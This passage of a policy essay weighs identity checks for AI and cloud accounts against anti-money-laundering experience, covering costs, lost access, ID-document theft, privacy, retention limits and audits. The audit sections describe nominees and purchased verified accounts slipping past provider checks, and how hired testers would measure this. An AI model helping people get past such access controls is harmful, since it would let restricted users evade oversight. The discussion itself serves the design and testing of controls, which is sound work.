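The $3 trillion is a rough guess, because criminals keep their finances secret. If the true figure were $1 trillion, the same recoveries would be 0.3% of it, which is still very low, and no plausible correction would make the rate high. The better objection to judging the rules by this percentage is that recovering money isn't their main purpose. Suppose 100 criminals would each have laundered $1 million, and the rules persuade 40 of them to give up. If police recover $1 million in total from the other 60, the recovery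 rate is 1.7%, although the rules prevented $40 million of laundering. *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (Levi, Reuter and Halliday, 2018) argued that governments had not collected the information needed to judge the system's effects.

Decades of bank checks have produced good evidence that the checks are expensive, but poor evidence of how much crime they prevent. A rule for AI accounts could leave the same gap if it only counted the checks that providers perform. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the technology industry expects stricter checks on users to bring higher compliance costs and possible privacy problems.

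### Closed accounts, stolen documents and missing papers

Banks often find it cheaper to drop a type of customer than to investigate each one. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, according to the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central banks. Low profits explain part of the fall, but banks also cited the cost and risk of money-laundering rules. This hurt small countries, charities working in war zones and migrants sending money home. An AI provider facing heavy liability could similarly drop customers in Malaysia, or every new company with foreign owners.

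Identity checks also create collections of documents worth stealing. Geudens, in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, points out that EU and US rules require banks to keep customers' identity records for five years after the relationship ends. He describes a theft, disclosed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in May 2025, in which criminals bribed overseas support staff to copy customer data, including images of identity documents. Encryption does little to stop an employee who is allowed to open the files. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a support contractor. Many had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age.

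A customer who sends an AI company a passport to appeal a ban takes the same kind of risk, although neither theft shows that any AI company's records are insecure. A thief who steals the image can use it to open accounts elsewhere, so identity checks can lead to more fraudulent accounts if the company protects its records badly.

Identity checks can exclude honest people who lack accepted documents. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Refugees may have left their documents behind, and other people hold documents that a foreign verification company does not recognise. At a service with 10 million honest applicants, a check that fails only 2% of them would shut out 200,000 people.

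### The case for privacy, and a reply

People ask AI models about illnesses, debts, marriages and politics. If every account is tied to a passport, the provider holds a record of what a named person asked, and a court or government may demand it. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no constitutional right to privacy in records held by their bank. A 2018 decision on mobile phone locations narrowed that principle but didn't overturn it. A journalist or a gay teenager in a hostile country could have good reason to avoid a service that required a passport, even if the provider never misused the information.

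Foreign governments also worry about American cloud checks. Allison and Triolo noted that French experts warned President Macron that the checks threatened privacy and trade secrets, and could slow AI development elsewhere. Allison and Triolo expected US officials to reply that the rules would initially affect only the handful of foreign companies rich enough to train the most advanced models. That was a fair answer for the 2024 proposal's reports on AI training, but not for its identity checks, which had no minimum size.

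The best reply to the privacy case is to write a limit on who gets checked into the rule. Suppose a cloud company has 2 million customers, of whom 500 rent more than 760 chips. A $50 check on every customer would cost $100 million. Spending $20,000 to investigate each of the 500 large customers would cost $10 million. Investigators could examine who will actually use the chips, and the other 1,999,500 customers would be left alone. For AI models, a check should be required when someone requests a restricted capability, so people could still ask about an illness or a divorce without showing a passport.

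Where a check is necessary, the provider can keep less data. A verification company could confirm that a document is genuine and that the customer has not already opened an account, then delete the images. If it checks a million people a year and deletes the images after 30 days, it holds about 82,000 sets of images at any time. If it keeps them for five years after each account closes, it will eventually hold more than 5 million.

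Investigators may later want a nominee's photograph that the provider has deleted. The provider could keep images only for open investigations, store the name and document number under separate controls, and require a court order to link them to a customer's prompts. Some people without identity documents could qualify through an employer, university or aid organisation that knows them and agrees to take responsibility for them.

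Some people would still object to limits of this kind because a threshold can fall over time and a system built for weapons research could later serve another purpose. Congress could reduce these risks by naming the permitted uses in the law and giving the rule an expiry date, so that officials would have to show results before renewing it.

### Testing the rule with hired nominees

Auditors could test a rule by hiring people to pose as nominees, which the shell-company experiments did not do. Regulators would need legal authority for the testers' false statements. The provider's senior management could agree to the programme without telling the staff who review accounts.

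Gun dealers have already faced tests like these. Sorenson and Vittes telephoned 120 dealers in large US cities for *Buying a handgun for someone else* (2003). Just over half were willing to sell when the caller said that a boyfriend or girlfriend "needs it", although the purchase would have been illegal. Those callers did not hide the arrangement, so the test measured whether dealers ignored an obvious warning sign.

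Testing can also change behaviour. Webster and colleagues (2006) studied stings in which undercover police staged illegal gun purchases and cities then sued the dealers involved. The flow of new guns to criminals fell by about 46% in Chicago, declined gradually in Detroit and did not change significantly in Gary, Indiana. Three cities are a small sample, and the lawsuits may have mattered as much as the stings, but the study measured the outcome police cared about rather than the number of forms dealers completed.

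An auditor testing cloud providers could hire 200 people, each with a different hidden principal and cover story, and 200 honest customers with similar backgrounds. The auditor would record four things:

- how many of each group the provider accepted;
- how much computing the nominees' principals used before anyone asked a question;
- whether the provider found the principal or only closed the account;
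- how long honest customers waited, and how many gave up.

If 120 of the 200 nominees passed the checks, the estimated pass rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The result would apply only to nominees who behave like the testers. A hired tester has less to lose than a real nominee and may lie more calmly. A real organiser, however, can practise against the same provider many times. Auditors would therefore have to vary the testers' stories and keep repeating the tests.

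They can also test the checks by buying accounts from the people who sell them. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months. They used patterns in how the merchants registered accounts to help Twitter disable an estimated 95% of those merchants' accounts. The identities were invented, so the same patterns would not expose a pool of willing nominees. But an auditor who buys verified Claude accounts could measure how long they last and what they cost.

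The price of a verified account is a useful measure because organisers have to pay it. If an account costs $60 before a rule and $600 a year later, nominees have probably become harder to recruit or accounts are closing sooner. Demand could also have risen, for instance because a new model came out, so auditors should compare prices at providers the rule covers with prices at those it doesn't. If the price stays at $60 while providers report millions of completed checks, the rule is adding cost without making nominees harder to find.
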